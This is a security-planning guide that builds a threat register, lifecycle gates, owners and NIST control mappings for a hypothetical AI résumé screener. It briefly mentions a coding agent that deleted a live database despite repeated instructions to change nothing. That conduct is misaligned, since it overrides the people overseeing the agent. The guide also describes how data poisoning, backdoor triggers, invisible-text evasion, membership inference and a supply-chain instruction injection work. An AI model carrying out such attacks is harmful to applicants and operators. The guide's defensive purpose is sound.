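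NIST may cover this attack, though. Vassilev and colleagues write that in supply-chain model poisoning a supplier may add malicious code to the model, so an employer could put code injection under NISTAML.051, even though Kiribuchi and colleagues leave the cell blank. The blanks under ATLAS may also be out of date, because the comparison is from 2025 and MITRE has added a lot of material since.

Ordinary intrusions, such as a phishing email that steals a recruiter's password, are a much larger omission, and a deliberate one. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using ATLAS for the steps that concern the model and ATT&CK for the steps around them. For the screener, ATT&CK would cover the theft and use of the password, and ATLAS would cover the membership inference that follows. This works well because the two catalogues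 describe different parts of the same attack, so nobody has to decide whether their entries mean the same thing.

### Crosswalks and their errors

Where catalogues do overlap, an organisation can join them with a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one to those of another. In principle, it can then keep its register in the terms of one catalogue and still have the coverage of several. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, including ATLAS. The vulnerabilities all concern generative AI, so the employer would find the crosswalk much more useful if its screener used a language model.

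Choosing attacks is difficult because catalogues classify them differently. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify attacks by technical method, while the NIST taxonomy starts with the type of AI and the attacker's goal. Five NIST entries for poisoning therefore correspond to the single entry "data poisoning" in Kiribuchi and colleagues' catalogue, and six NIST entries correspond to its "prompt injection". Three attacks in that catalogue correspond to NIST's Reconstruction.

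These differences add up when somebody follows a match from one table to the next. Suppose the employer wants the ATLAS equivalent of Targeted Poisoning (NISTAML.024). One table matches it to "data poisoning", which the next matches to several ATLAS techniques, including Erode Dataset Integrity. Each match is reasonable as a rough correspondence, but the employer ends up with a technique that does something different from targeted poisoning, which leaves most predictions unchanged.

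Similar names can also mislead. Kiribuchi and colleagues match "prompt stealing" to Data Extraction and put NIST's Prompt Extraction entry (.035) under prompt injection. They may have good technical grounds for this, but someone matching the entries by title would pair prompt stealing with Prompt Extraction.

Other matches look like plain mistakes. In a set of conference slides, Chang (2026), in *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, maps threats found in model files to OWASP, ATLAS and NIST:

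- She maps template injection, where an attacker hides code in a template stored with the model, to NIST's Targeted Poisoning (.024). An employer that followed this match would check its hiring records when it ought to check the model file.
- She maps code execution to Backdoor Poisoning (.023). Code that runs when a file is opened does not need a poisoned training set or a trigger in the input.
- For weight reconstruction, which means recovering a model's parameters, she gives no NIST entry at all, although it is a form of Model Extraction (.031). The ATLAS match is Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), while ATLAS had a technique specifically for extracting a model.

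A missing match is particularly easy to misread as a gap in the other catalogue. Cisco's *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, an earlier list online in January 2025, has a category for content crafted so that a model will misinterpret it. The ATLAS column has "N/A" for this category, but ATLAS has techniques for evading a model and for crafting adversarial data.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that most crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act match individual controls without considering how the underlying documents differ, so a mapping can fail without any visible sign. The same problem applies to attack catalogues, where a wrong match still has a valid code in every cell and so looks correct.

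The only real way to check a match is to read both definitions and compare the access each entry assumes, the component it targets and the effect it has. If any of these differ, the employer should record in the register that the match is partial and how. Reading definitions is slow for a catalogue of a hundred entries but manageable for a register of five lines, which is a good reason to select the attacks before consulting a crosswalk.

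### Merged taxonomies

The alternative to joining catalogues is to replace them with one that tries to cover everything. Cisco's framework of December 2025 is the most prominent attempt. It has three levels:

- 19 objectives, which are the attackers' aims, numbered OB-001 to OB-019
- 40 techniques, with codes such as AITech-8.1 for membership inference
- 112 subtechniques, which are variants of the techniques

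A fourth level, procedures, would describe the exact tools and steps, but Cisco leaves it out because the details change constantly. Twenty-five of the subtechniques are kinds of harmful content, such as profanity, unauthorised medical advice and hallucinations, which a model may produce with or without an attacker.

Cisco's main argument for a merged taxonomy, in its post *Evolving With Agentic Risk* (about September 2026), is that the existing frameworks gave security teams and executives no shared language for planning defences or explaining AI risk. A merged taxonomy also connects attacks with their results. A tester can check whether a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) produces a particular kind of harmful content, and record both in the same scheme.

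A risk register should arguably include unintended failures as well as attacks. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025), which covers security, privacy, fairness and reliability, concludes that misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice, while academic research concentrates on novel attacks. An employer's screener might do most of its harm by being unfair or inaccurate, with no attacker involved, and a register limited to attacks would not record this.

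However, a list that covers everything is harder to narrow down by access, because some failures, such as hallucinations, don't need an attacker in the way that evasion does. Version 2 of the taxonomy adds more entries of this kind, including one for agents that exceed their authority. Cisco's post gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 after people had repeatedly told it to change nothing. To decide which of these failures apply, an organisation has to ask what the system can do and what its outputs affect. This is a different exercise from assessing an attacker's access and may need different people.

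An organisation also cannot safely select attacks by objective, because Cisco gives each technique one primary objective, even when the technique serves many. For example, Cisco files Detection Evasion under Supply Chain Compromise while acknowledging that the technique helps with nearly every other objective. An organisation that ruled out supply-chain attacks and dropped the whole heading would miss Detection Evasion too.

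A merged taxonomy may also lack the detail a particular system needs. *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, Cisco's public page for the taxonomy, presents it as a guide to generative AI threats. In the 2025 version, the techniques under Adversarial Evasion mostly concern attacks that adapt to a particular agent, tool or environment, and none clearly covers a résumé worded to fool a classifier. Poisoning has subtechniques for knowledge bases and reinforcement learning, but none for the targeted poisoning of ordinary training records. The employer would have to read 171 entries at three levels and would still have trouble placing two of its five lines.

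### Codes that change meaning

Whichever catalogue an organisation chooses, its register will refer to entries by their codes, and these can be ambiguous. In the first version of Cisco's report, the body describes OB-002 as data theft and AITech-1.3 as multi-agent prompt injection, but the appendix, which contains the full list, defines them as jailbreak and goal manipulation. A register entry that gives only "OB-002" could therefore mean either data theft or jailbreak.

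Version 2 of the taxonomy does not settle this. Cisco merged jailbreak into OB-001 because researchers often disagree about whether an attack is a jailbreak or a prompt injection, and then reused the old codes. OB-002 is now Agentic Autonomy Failures, and AITech-2.1, formerly jailbreak, is now Excessive Agency. The merger is sensible, because a distinction that experts cannot apply consistently produces poor records. But an old register entry for AITech-2.1 now refers to Excessive Agency, and software that checks codes against the current list would accept it.

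Cisco's own documents also use the codes inconsistently. In Chang's slides, AISubtech-9.1.3 means unauthorised network access in one table and code obfuscation in another. Tool shadowing is 12.1.5 in the slides and 12.1.4 in the report. Cisco says that AIUC-1, a standard for evaluating AI agents, maps its requirements to the framework's risks, so those mappings would need checking after every renumbering.

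Other catalogues have milder versions of the problem. ATLAS kept the number AML.T0018 but changed the name that goes with it. Kiribuchi and colleagues list it as Backdoor ML Model, while Chang uses the later name, Manipulate AI Model. NIST's outline writes a sample identifier as "NIST AML.011", with a space that the taxonomy does not use, so an exact text search for one form would miss the other.

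For the résumé screener, the NIST taxonomy is the best main catalogue. It covers predictive systems in more detail than Cisco's framework does, and NIST plans to attach its attack identifiers to the controls in the overlays, so the employer should eventually be able to use the same codes to find controls. The employer can then go through ATLAS and the table by Kiribuchi and colleagues once to look for attacks it has missed. Each line of the register should give the catalogue's edition, the attack's code and name, and a sentence describing it in the employer's own words. The poisoning line might read: "NIST AI 100-2, March 2025 edition, NISTAML.024, Targeted Poisoning: an interviewer falsifies outcomes so that the next update favours a chosen candidate." If NIST renumbers the entry, readers can still identify the attack from the sentence.

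## Placing attacks in the AI lifecycle and assigning owners

Each line of the employer's register lists an attack and the people who could carry it out. It also needs a lifecycle stage, an owner and a decision point, which is a moment when a named person can hold the system back. The stage is the hardest to assign because an attack may enter at one stage, be best stopped at another and cause damage that becomes visible at a third, often to people who never see the training data.

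### How poisoned applications reach the model

Suppose an interviewer and a friend carry out the backdoor attack listed in the register, which teaches the model to reward an odd phrase. The interviewer files the false reports in the spring. In June, the employer sends them to the vendor with the rest of the batch, and the updated model goes into service in July. The friend applies in September, and the screener ranks the application near the top. In November, a recruiter starts to wonder why it ranked so high.

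The employer's best chance to stop this came in June. Comparing the interviewers' reports might have shown that one interviewer was unusually generous, or that colleagues who met the same candidates disagreed. In July, the vendor could have run the old and new versions on the same test résumés, but those would not have contained the odd phrase, so the new version would probably have looked fine. By September, the employer had only another ordinary résumé to examine. The recruiter who noticed in November had no access to the training data, and may not have known that it included interview reports.

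ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, similarly requires developers who use training data from public sources to record where it came from and how they used it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The employer needs a record of which batches of its own data went into each version of the model. Without it, nobody can follow up the recruiter's suspicion.

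The employer also needs to keep old batches and old versions for a while. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* that reviewing the training data afterwards can help identify some root causes. Returning to the version from before July would remove the backdoor, but the next update would restore it unless somebody had taken the false reports out of the data. Keeping old résumés may conflict with a duty to delete applicants' data, so the employer has to choose a retention period that allows for a delay of several months.

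The stages differ for the other attacks on the register:

| Attack | Where it enters | Where somebody could stop it | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use, when an applicant uploads a résumé | Testing before release; checks on incoming files | At the interview |
| Targeted Poisoning | In the interview reports | Before the reports go to the vendor | After the update, if at all |
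| Backdoor Poisoning | In the interview reports, and later in a résumé with the phrase | Before the reports go to the vendor | At the interview, unless the dishonest interviewer conducts it |
| Membership Inference | In use, through a recruiter's account | During training; limits on queries | In the query log, if anybody reads it |
| Model Poisoning | At the vendor or one of its suppliers | The vendor's own checks; testing before release | After an update, or in a warning from the vendor |

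### Lifecycle models

An organisation can take its AI lifecycle stages from several published sources. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) acknowledges that international frameworks define the AI lifecycle inconsistently. The sources also serve different purposes, which matters more than their names for the stages.

Vassilev and colleagues use two stages, training and deployment, to label when the attacker acts. These labels show where an attack enters the lifecycle but don't assign anyone a task.

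NIST's January outline for the control overlays labels controls by lifecycle stage, which shows an organisation when to act. The stages are training, deployment and maintenance, and the outline uses "continuous" for controls needed throughout. Of the 11 controls that NIST describes in detail, five are continuous. Threat modelling and quality metrics are labelled for training and deployment but not for maintenance, which is odd because the employer in the example keeps updating its model after interviews and hires. The employer could treat each update as a new round of training and apply both controls again, but the outline has no instruction to do so.

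The five phases of the UK code are secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The code is voluntary, and the government intended it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. EN 304 223 has the same five phases and 13 principles as the UK code, and divides the principles into 72 provisions.

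Both documents divide most of the duties among three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it, and data custodians control data permissions and integrity. ETSI requires developers to test whatever they release, and operators to test the system again before deploying it. Operators must also keep logs and adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. All three roles must check and clean the data, and do so again when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. This is probably the standard's most important provision for the résumé screener.

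However, ETSI lists it under development, along with the operator's duty to test before deployment. Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions, so an employer that bought a finished product and read only the later phases would miss much of what applies to it.

ISO/IEC 5338 is broader. It extends the general standards for software and systems engineering to AI, with 33 processes that range from acquisition and supply to disposal. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). Organisations that develop or buy AI systems can use it, and it suits those that want to fit security into their existing project procedures.

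The standard also highlights drift, in which the data or the model's desired behaviour changes over time and the model becomes less accurate. Retraining on recent data is a normal response. But ETSI lists both drift and poisoning as possible causes of unexpected behaviour, and if the cause is poisoning, retraining on recent data could make the problem worse. The maintenance team should find out which is the cause before it starts an update.

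Booth and colleagues wrote NIST SP 800-218A for generative AI and very large general-purpose models. The guide addresses producers of models, producers of systems that contain them, and organisations that buy those systems. It does not formally cover a predictive screener, and it leaves out deployment and operation, but the vendor could still follow its concrete development tasks. Under the guide, model producers should check training data for signs of poisoning before using it, verify any model they acquire, and retest a model after retraining it or adding a source of data. They should also decide in advance when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier version.

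Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Toward Secure and Compliant AI*, propose a six-phase lifecycle for language systems, with separate phases for retraining and decommissioning. They argue that no existing framework covers the whole lifecycle of these systems, although their comparison leaves out the UK code and ISO/IEC 5338. Still, a separate retraining phase is a good idea for any system that learns from its own results.

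ETSI's phases are the most useful for the screener because they come with duties for each role and continue to the end of the system's life. The employer should add retraining as a sixth phase.

### Gates

The screener needs four gates, which are decision points that the organisation fixes in advance. Work stops at each gate until a named person has answered a question and recorded the evidence.

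The first is data acceptance, before each batch of résumés and outcomes goes to the vendor. The person responsible checks whether the employer knows who wrote each record and whether there is any sign that somebody has manipulated the batch. They can then accept the batch, remove some records or refuse it. To make refusal practical, the contract should let the employer skip an update and keep the existing model for another six months.

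Before release, when the model has yet to score a real applicant, the employer needs to establish whether this version has passed its tests for every attack on the register and who accepts the remaining risk. NIST's outline similarly expects organisations not to deploy a model that fails their quality metrics. The tests have to cover the employer's own setup, including the web form and the recruiters' accounts.

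At the model-change gate, the employer has to establish what changed and which register entries and tests the change affects. ETSI recommends that developers treat major updates as new versions and repeat the security tests. ETSI does not define "major", and NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. An update that contained a few false interview reports among thousands of honest ones would look minor. The employer should therefore use this gate for every retraining, new setting, new vendor component and change in who can see the scores.

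The questions at the last gate, retirement, are who still holds the model, the résumés and the interview reports, and who will confirm their deletion. ETSI requires developers and operators to involve the data custodians at this point and to delete the data and configuration details securely. The vendor's copy of the screener remains open to membership inference as long as anyone can query it. If the vendor used that copy as the starting point for another customer's model, any backdoor in it could carry over.

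### Owners

Each company's duties depend on its ETSI roles. The vendor is a developer because it creates and adapts the model. The employer is a system operator because it uses the screener in its own hiring, and a data custodian because it controls the résumés and interview reports. The vendor may also be an operator, since ETSI's definition includes companies that deploy a system for others under contract. ETSI's operator definition also includes responsibility for ongoing maintenance, which the UK code's definition does not. If the employer moved the model to its own servers and retrained it, the employer would also become a developer.

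The UK government also gives a table of typical cases, but it is less reliable than the definitions. The table lists an organisation that builds a system for its own use only as a probable developer, but under the definitions, an organisation that also deploys the system is both developer and operator.

Applicants do not fit any of ETSI's roles well. They are not really end-users, whom ETSI defines as employees and consumers who use an AI system. The name "affected entities" suits them, but its definition refers to people "not directly affected" by the system or its decisions, which may be a drafting error. ETSI recommends helping affected entities during and after an incident, and the employer should help applicants too, regardless of the wording.

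A role belongs to a company, whereas an owner has to be a person. The employer might assign its entries like this:

| Register entry | Owner at the employer | Who does the work | Main gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Head of recruitment | The vendor tests the model; the IT department checks incoming files | Release, model change |
| Targeted Poisoning and Backdoor Poisoning | HR data manager | An HR analyst compares interviewers' reports; the vendor compares model versions | Data acceptance, model change |
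| Membership Inference | IT security manager | The IT department limits and logs queries; the vendor deletes the model at the end | Release, retirement |
| Model Poisoning | Contract manager | The vendor protects the parameters; the IT security manager reviews its evidence | Release, model change |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (provisional) | Contract manager | The vendor states in writing what reads the résumés | Release |

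The vendor does a lot of the work but does not own any of the entries. It can fix the model or refuse to, but only the employer can stop using the screener or explain a rejection to an applicant.

The HR data manager should not conduct interviews, since interviewers are the most likely source of poisoned records. The head of recruitment probably wants the screener in service as soon as possible, so somebody else should decide when to release it. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend that a design be reviewed by a qualified person who was not involved in it.

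### When the supplier trains the model

The vendor in the example has been cooperative so far, but in practice the employer may not know how the model has changed, or even that it has. NIST assumes in its outline that threat modelling and quality metrics will be consistent whether the organisation trains the model itself or buys it from a vendor. This is a reasonable goal, but a small customer may have no way to make a large vendor comply.

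The employer still controls the data it sends, so it can carry out the data acceptance check without access to the training process. It can also test the model from outside by running a fixed set of résumés through each version and checking whether the scores have shifted, although this is unlikely to reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger. To run this test before an update reaches real applicants, the employer needs access to the new version while the old one is still running. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers offer such previews and keep versions separate.

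For everything else, the employer depends on the contract. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that names the party responsible for each task and sets out how each party will attest that it has done its share. For the screener, the agreement could cover the following points:

- The vendor gives notice of every update, with a version number, and allows time to test it.
- The vendor lists the sources of the training data, including data from other customers.
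- The vendor reports any threat it cannot resolve. ETSI already requires developers to tell operators about these.
- The vendor restores an earlier version within an agreed time if the employer asks.
- The vendor confirms deletion in writing when the contract ends.

A promise in a contract is weaker evidence than a test result, and the employer should record it as a promise. Some evidence cannot be used for a hosted model. For example, ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, for components they make available to others, so that customers can check that they received the genuine file. An employer using a hosted model cannot make this check because it never receives the file.

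Suppliers also depend on other suppliers. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious instructions to the public code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. Arora and Hastings report that the compromised version was released through the usual marketplace and may have affected up to a million developers, but that a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Customers who installed updates automatically had no gate where they could stop the compromised version.

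According to the UK government, companies that sell models without developing or deploying them are probably outside the code's scope. If the employer buys through such a reseller, it could have a contract with one company while another holds all the information about training. It should ask for the developer's commitments in writing before it signs.

If the vendor will not explain how it built or secured the model, ETSI still allows the employer to use the model. The employer must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place. A justification such as "no other supplier offers this" is acceptable. These steps keep the employer from overlooking the problem, but they make applicants safer only if the controls work.

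### How the assignments fail

The most obvious mistake is making the security team responsible for dealing with poisoning when it cannot see the data pipeline. Interview reports are confidential, so HR may have good reasons to keep IT staff from reading them. A security manager who owns the entry could then check the servers thoroughly and never learn that one interviewer's reports were false. Several of the data scientists Mink and colleagues interviewed had no contact with their company's security specialists, so even an informal warning might not get through. The employer can give the security manager a summary of the scores by interviewer, with names removed, or make somebody in HR the owner. Either owner needs the authority to hold back a batch of data.

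Another failure is to pass a gate once and never return to it. If the vendor updates its model twice a year, it will have replaced the model four times within two years of an approval. Project teams often dissolve after launch, so nobody may remember that the approval depended on, for example, applicants not seeing their scores. An approval tied to a version number lapses when the version changes, but this only works if the vendor announces its updates. If it doesn't, the employer should also set an expiry date and run its fixed set of résumés every month to look for unexplained changes.

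A register can also look complete when some entries have no real owner. The owner may be listed as "IT", "the vendor" or somebody who left last year, none of which identifies a person who will act. Standards can contribute to this problem. Eleven of ETSI's 13 principles apply primarily to two or more roles, and developers and operators share responsibility for tasks such as preparing an incident plan. Each company can then assume that the other is doing the work, much as the organisations Kumar and colleagues studied tended to leave security to their suppliers.

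To find these gaps, the employer can ask each owner to confirm in writing that the entry is theirs and to say what they would do if the attack happened tomorrow. If an owner says they would call the vendor, the employer can check whether they know whom to call and whether the contract obliges that person to answer. If nobody will take an entry, it should go to the executive responsible for the screener, who can either assign it with the necessary time and money or stop using the system.

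## Turning attacks into security controls

The employer's register now lists five attacks and a provisional sixth, each with an owner and a set of gates, but not yet the safeguards each owner has to put in place. The mitigations in the NIST taxonomy are mostly techniques from research papers, such as adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them. The entries in SP 800-53 are general safeguards, such as "least privilege" and "impact analyses". Somebody has to decide which of these would help against falsified interview reports and how they would apply in a hiring department.

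NIST is trying to make these decisions once for everyone in its AI control overlays, which are unfinished. The overlays are the most direct official attempt to turn attacks into controls.

### How NIST builds an overlay

An overlay adjusts SP 800-53 to one kind of system or setting. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), a set of slides, lists several existing overlays, including ones for industrial control systems, high-performance computing and especially valuable government assets. NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely the same as for other software, so it is extending SP 800-53, which many organisations already use. This approach suits the many attacks that begin with a stolen password or an unpatched server, but it suits poisoning and evasion less well because the attacker may do only what the system allows, such as upload a résumé.

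Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, described a method with four steps. (Vassilev is also the lead author of the NIST taxonomy.)

1. Choose a use case.
2. Assess the cybersecurity risks that AI adds in that case.
3. Select controls for those risks and tailor them. Tailoring can mean narrowing a control's scope, filling in its blanks, replacing it with a substitute or explaining how to implement it.
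4. Compare the result with the controls the organisation already has, and find the gaps.

For model poisoning, they listed 11 possible controls, including least privilege, change control, system monitoring and integrity checks, but did not treat the list as complete. Identifying the controls an organisation already has is not enough for their fourth step, because the organisation may not have applied each control to every component. For example, it might scan every laptop for malicious code but never scan its model files.

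In its January 2026 outline for predictive AI, NIST turned this into a more specific procedure. It maps the attacks and mitigations in its taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, identifies the controls an organisation should already have because they are in the moderate-impact baseline, and tailors controls to the use case.

Five of the 11 controls that NIST works through in the overlay are already in the moderate baseline. NIST seems to keep a baseline control when AI changes how an organisation should apply it. For example, most organisations already keep a record of their server configurations, but it may omit the machine-learning libraries, the data pipeline and the model's settings. NIST also lists, by title only, 48 other controls that it might include. They range from provenance and penetration testing to automatic voltage controls.

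NIST can tailor a control by changing its requirement, filling in a blank that the catalogue leaves to the organisation, or adding to the discussion that accompanies the requirement. It adds to the discussion for all 11 controls, fills in a blank for one (how often to scan for vulnerabilities), and changes none of the requirements.

An organisation that adopts a control from SP 800-53 commits itself to the requirement, not to the discussion that explains it. An assessor who reads only the requirement could pass the employer on least privilege without looking at the data sent to the vendor. To prevent this, the employer should copy the parts of NIST's discussion that it intends to follow into its own statement of the control.

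### Four controls in the résumé screener

Each worked entry contains a lifecycle stage, any assumptions, the tailoring and the identifiers of relevant attacks. A number in brackets in a control code refers to an enhancement, an optional addition to a base control.

| Control | In moderate baseline | Stage | What NIST assumes | Attacks cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Continuous | Access to the AI system may be part of the organisation-wide system for managing access | Model Poisoning (.011), Data Poisoning (.013) |
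| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Continuous | The analysis can build on existing processes | Evasion (.022) |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Deployment, maintenance | Ordinary IT methods may prevent leaks during training | Privacy compromises (.03) and the four attacks under them (.031 to .034) |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Continuous | Monitoring tools already analyse all IT activity | Model Extraction (.031) |

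Least privilege means giving each user only the access their work requires. NIST extends this to machines, suggesting that organisations give each training pipeline, scoring service and monitoring agent its own identity and restrict service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. The employer could let interviewers file a report on candidates they have met but not change it afterwards. Recruiters would see scores only for their own vacancies, and the account that sends data to the vendor would only be able to read the approved batch.

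These limits would prevent someone who stole a recruiter's password from rewriting a year of interview outcomes. They would not prevent an interviewer from lying in their own report, since interviewers need access to write reports. AC-06 is therefore relevant to data poisoning, as NIST indicates, but only to poisoning by people who have no legitimate reason to access the records.

CM-04 requires an organisation to analyse a change to a system before making it. NIST adds that the analysis should cover machine-learning frameworks, libraries, containers and the data pipeline, and should consider how the change would affect the model's behaviour. The screener offers a plausible example of why NIST links this control to evasion. Suppose the vendor replaces the software that extracts text from uploaded files. The old version ignored white text on a white background, but the new one extracts it.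 The model has not changed, yet applicants can now raise their scores by adding a paragraph of invisible keywords. An analysis limited to known security flaws in the new software would miss this.

SC-07(10) requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving the system and to test at set intervals whether information can get out. In an ordinary network, this might mean blocking large transfers to unknown addresses. In the overlay, NIST is concerned that a deployed model can reveal information through normal use. Membership inference works this way. A recruiter carrying out the attack would see only scores they are entitled to see, so a network filter would not flag it. The employer could instead show scores in broad bands, such as "interview" and "review", and limit how many résumés one account can submit in a day. Both measures make the attack harder but do not rule it out.

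NIST's advice on testing this control fits the screener less well. NIST suggests looking for places where an attacker could "seed" the model with data to extract more, and supports this by quoting the taxonomy's chapter on generative AI about attackers who already know part of what they are trying to extract. A language model given the first half of a confidential document may produce the second half, but a classifier that returns a score doesn't generate text.

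SI-04(02) calls for automated tools that analyse events in real time or near real time. NIST wants these tools to track all interactions with the training data and the deployed model, and to detect poisoning attempts, evasion attempts, and unusual responses that might mean someone is extracting information. The organisation sets the thresholds and decides whom to alert.

Setting a threshold is the hard part of using the screener. Suppose an employer looks for unusually generous interviewers among a group of 40, using a threshold that an honest interviewer would exceed in 5% of batches. The tool would then flag two honest interviewers per batch on average, while a dishonest one who falsified two reports out of 20 might not stand out. The alerts would still be useful for showing an HR analyst where to start reading, but a single alert isn't enough reason to reject a batch.

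### Looking up controls by attack

The attack identifiers ought to let an organisation go straight from its threat register to the controls it needs. The employer can try this with the 11 worked entries, by looking for every control that cites a code in its register:

| Register entry | Controls that cite its codes |
|---|---|
| Evasion (.022) | CM-04; SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses; SA-15(01), Quality Metrics; SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information |
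| Targeted Poisoning (.024, .012, .013) | AC-06; CM-02, Baseline Configuration; RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning; SA-11(02) |
| Backdoor Poisoning (.023, .021) | None |
| Membership Inference (.033) | SC-07(10) |
| Model Poisoning (.051) | SA-11(02) |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (.015, provisional) | None |

The last row is empty because NIST plans a separate overlay for generative AI. That does not explain the absence of backdoor poisoning, which is one of the main attacks on predictive systems and a serious possibility in a screener that learns from its own results. NIST may eventually cite it in the controls it has listed only by title, and should do so in several of them.

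The search also misses SI-04(02), although NIST's text for that control mentions both poisoning and evasion. The only code attached to it is Model Extraction (.031), which the employer dropped from its register because the attack would take enough invented applications to be noticed. That reasoning depends on monitoring, so searching by code would leave out the control that justified dropping the attack.

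The missing codes are probably an oversight. Pillitteri and Vassilev included system monitoring (the base control SI-04) among the controls for model poisoning in their September example. That example concerned generative AI, but there is no obvious reason why monitoring would help against a poisoned language model and not a poisoned classifier.

Other entries have similar problems. SC-05(03) covers detecting denial-of-service attacks, but NIST links it only to Model Extraction and to none of the attacks in the taxonomy that make a system unavailable. NIST also links vulnerability scanning (RA-05) to Targeted Poisoning. A scanner might help by finding a flaw through which an intruder could reach the interview records, but it would never find a false report.

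A control's code alone does not show whether the control prevents an attack, detects it, or does neither. Least privilege can prevent some poisoning, and monitoring can detect it. Threat modelling (SA-11(02)) does neither by itself, though it may lead someone to choose a control that does. NIST's format gives all three the same status. If the employer counts an attack as covered whenever some control cites it, supply-chain model poisoning will look covered even if the only control applied is threat modelling.

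The employer can still use the outline as a source of candidates, provided that it reads the text of each control as well as the codes. For every match, it should write down what the control does to the attack and what it leaves alone. The mapping for the screener might look like this:

| Attack | Controls | What the employer does | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | SI-10, Information Input Validation; CM-04 | Scores only text that a recruiter can see, and checks this again whenever the file-reading software changes | Well-chosen keywords in plain sight |
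| Targeted Poisoning and Backdoor Poisoning | AC-05, Separation of Duties; AC-06; SR-04, Provenance | Has somebody who does not interview approve each batch, and records who wrote every report and which model version learned from it | A few plausible false reports |
| Membership Inference | SC-07(10); SI-04(02) | Shows bands instead of exact scores, and limits and logs each account's queries | One or two queries about one person |
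| Model Poisoning | SA-11(02); SR-04 | Obtains the vendor's threat model and a record of where the model came from | Tampering that the vendor has not noticed |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (provisional) | SI-10 | Applies the same check for invisible text until the vendor says what reads the résumés | Instructions in visible text |

NIST has so far listed SI-10 and SR-04, among other controls, only by title. AC-05, which stops one person from controlling every step of a sensitive task, is on neither of NIST's lists, presumably because it belongs to the moderate baseline and NIST saw no need to explain it for AI. Yet it may be the most useful control against a dishonest interviewer, and an employer that looked only in the overlay would not find it.

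### The moderate baseline and small firms

NIST can keep the overlay short by starting from the moderate baseline, but the overlay then lists only additions to controls the reader may not have in place. Under the federal standard for classifying systems, "moderate" impact means a breach could have a serious adverse effect on the organisation or individuals. The moderate baseline contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements, which a federal agency has staff to manage.

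Suppose instead that the employer has 60 staff and one IT administrator, and that its recruiters share a login. The overlay would advise the firm to give its training pipeline a unique identity. This is sound advice, but the shared login is a more serious weakness, and the overlay doesn't cover it because the firm is supposed to have fixed it already. NIST also includes some enhancements without their base controls. The instructions for SC-07(10), for example, are written for an organisation that already controls the traffic at the edge of its network. A small firm could complete every entry and wrongly believe it was secure.

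The assumption is also fairly new. In September 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev assumed only that an organisation had a security programme, a stated risk tolerance, some controls and a process for checking them. NIST added the moderate baseline in January and immediately questioned it. Its questions for the workshop included whether the baseline adequately captures the risks of AI systems, where it might miss new ones, and what could replace it. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption in light of the answers.

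One replacement would be a complete list of controls for each use case, with no baseline behind it. NIST already allows this, because an overlay can be a fully specified set of controls derived independently of the baselines. Large organisations could skip the controls they already have, but a small firm could not easily tell what a shorter list had left out. NIST could also publish both the complete list and the short one.

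Until then, a small firm can use the assumptions in the worked entries as a first checklist. These assumptions include an access management system, a process for assessing changes, protection against malicious code and denial-of-service attacks, and tools that monitor IT activity. A vendor that hosts the screener may supply some of these, in which case they belong in the contract. The firm would still need to add separation of duties and other basic controls that none of the entries mentions. With 60 staff, it might struggle to find someone outside the interviewing team to approve the data, so the owner may have to do it.

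The moderate baseline can be too weak for larger organisations. If a breach of an AI system could have severe or catastrophic effects, the organisation should start with the high baseline before adding anything from the overlay.

### Where the overlays stand

NIST issued a concept paper in August 2025. In its answers to common questions about the project, NIST said it aimed to release a first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, the date had moved to the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. NIST planned to have two documents by then, IR 8605 on the method and IR 8605A on predictive AI. Further volumes would cover generative AI, AI developers and agents, and NIST planned to finalize the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

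As of NIST's update on 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the concept paper and the outline, and none of the drafts. NIST changed the project's name because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so anyone looking for the overlays has to search under both names.

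For predictive AI, the employer therefore has only 11 draft entries and a list of titles. It has even less if its vendor uses a language model, because the generative overlay comes later in the series. The vendor's own duties belong in the volume for developers. NIST has suggested that this volume could map SP 800-53 controls to the development practices in SP 800-218A, but described the work as "resources pending".

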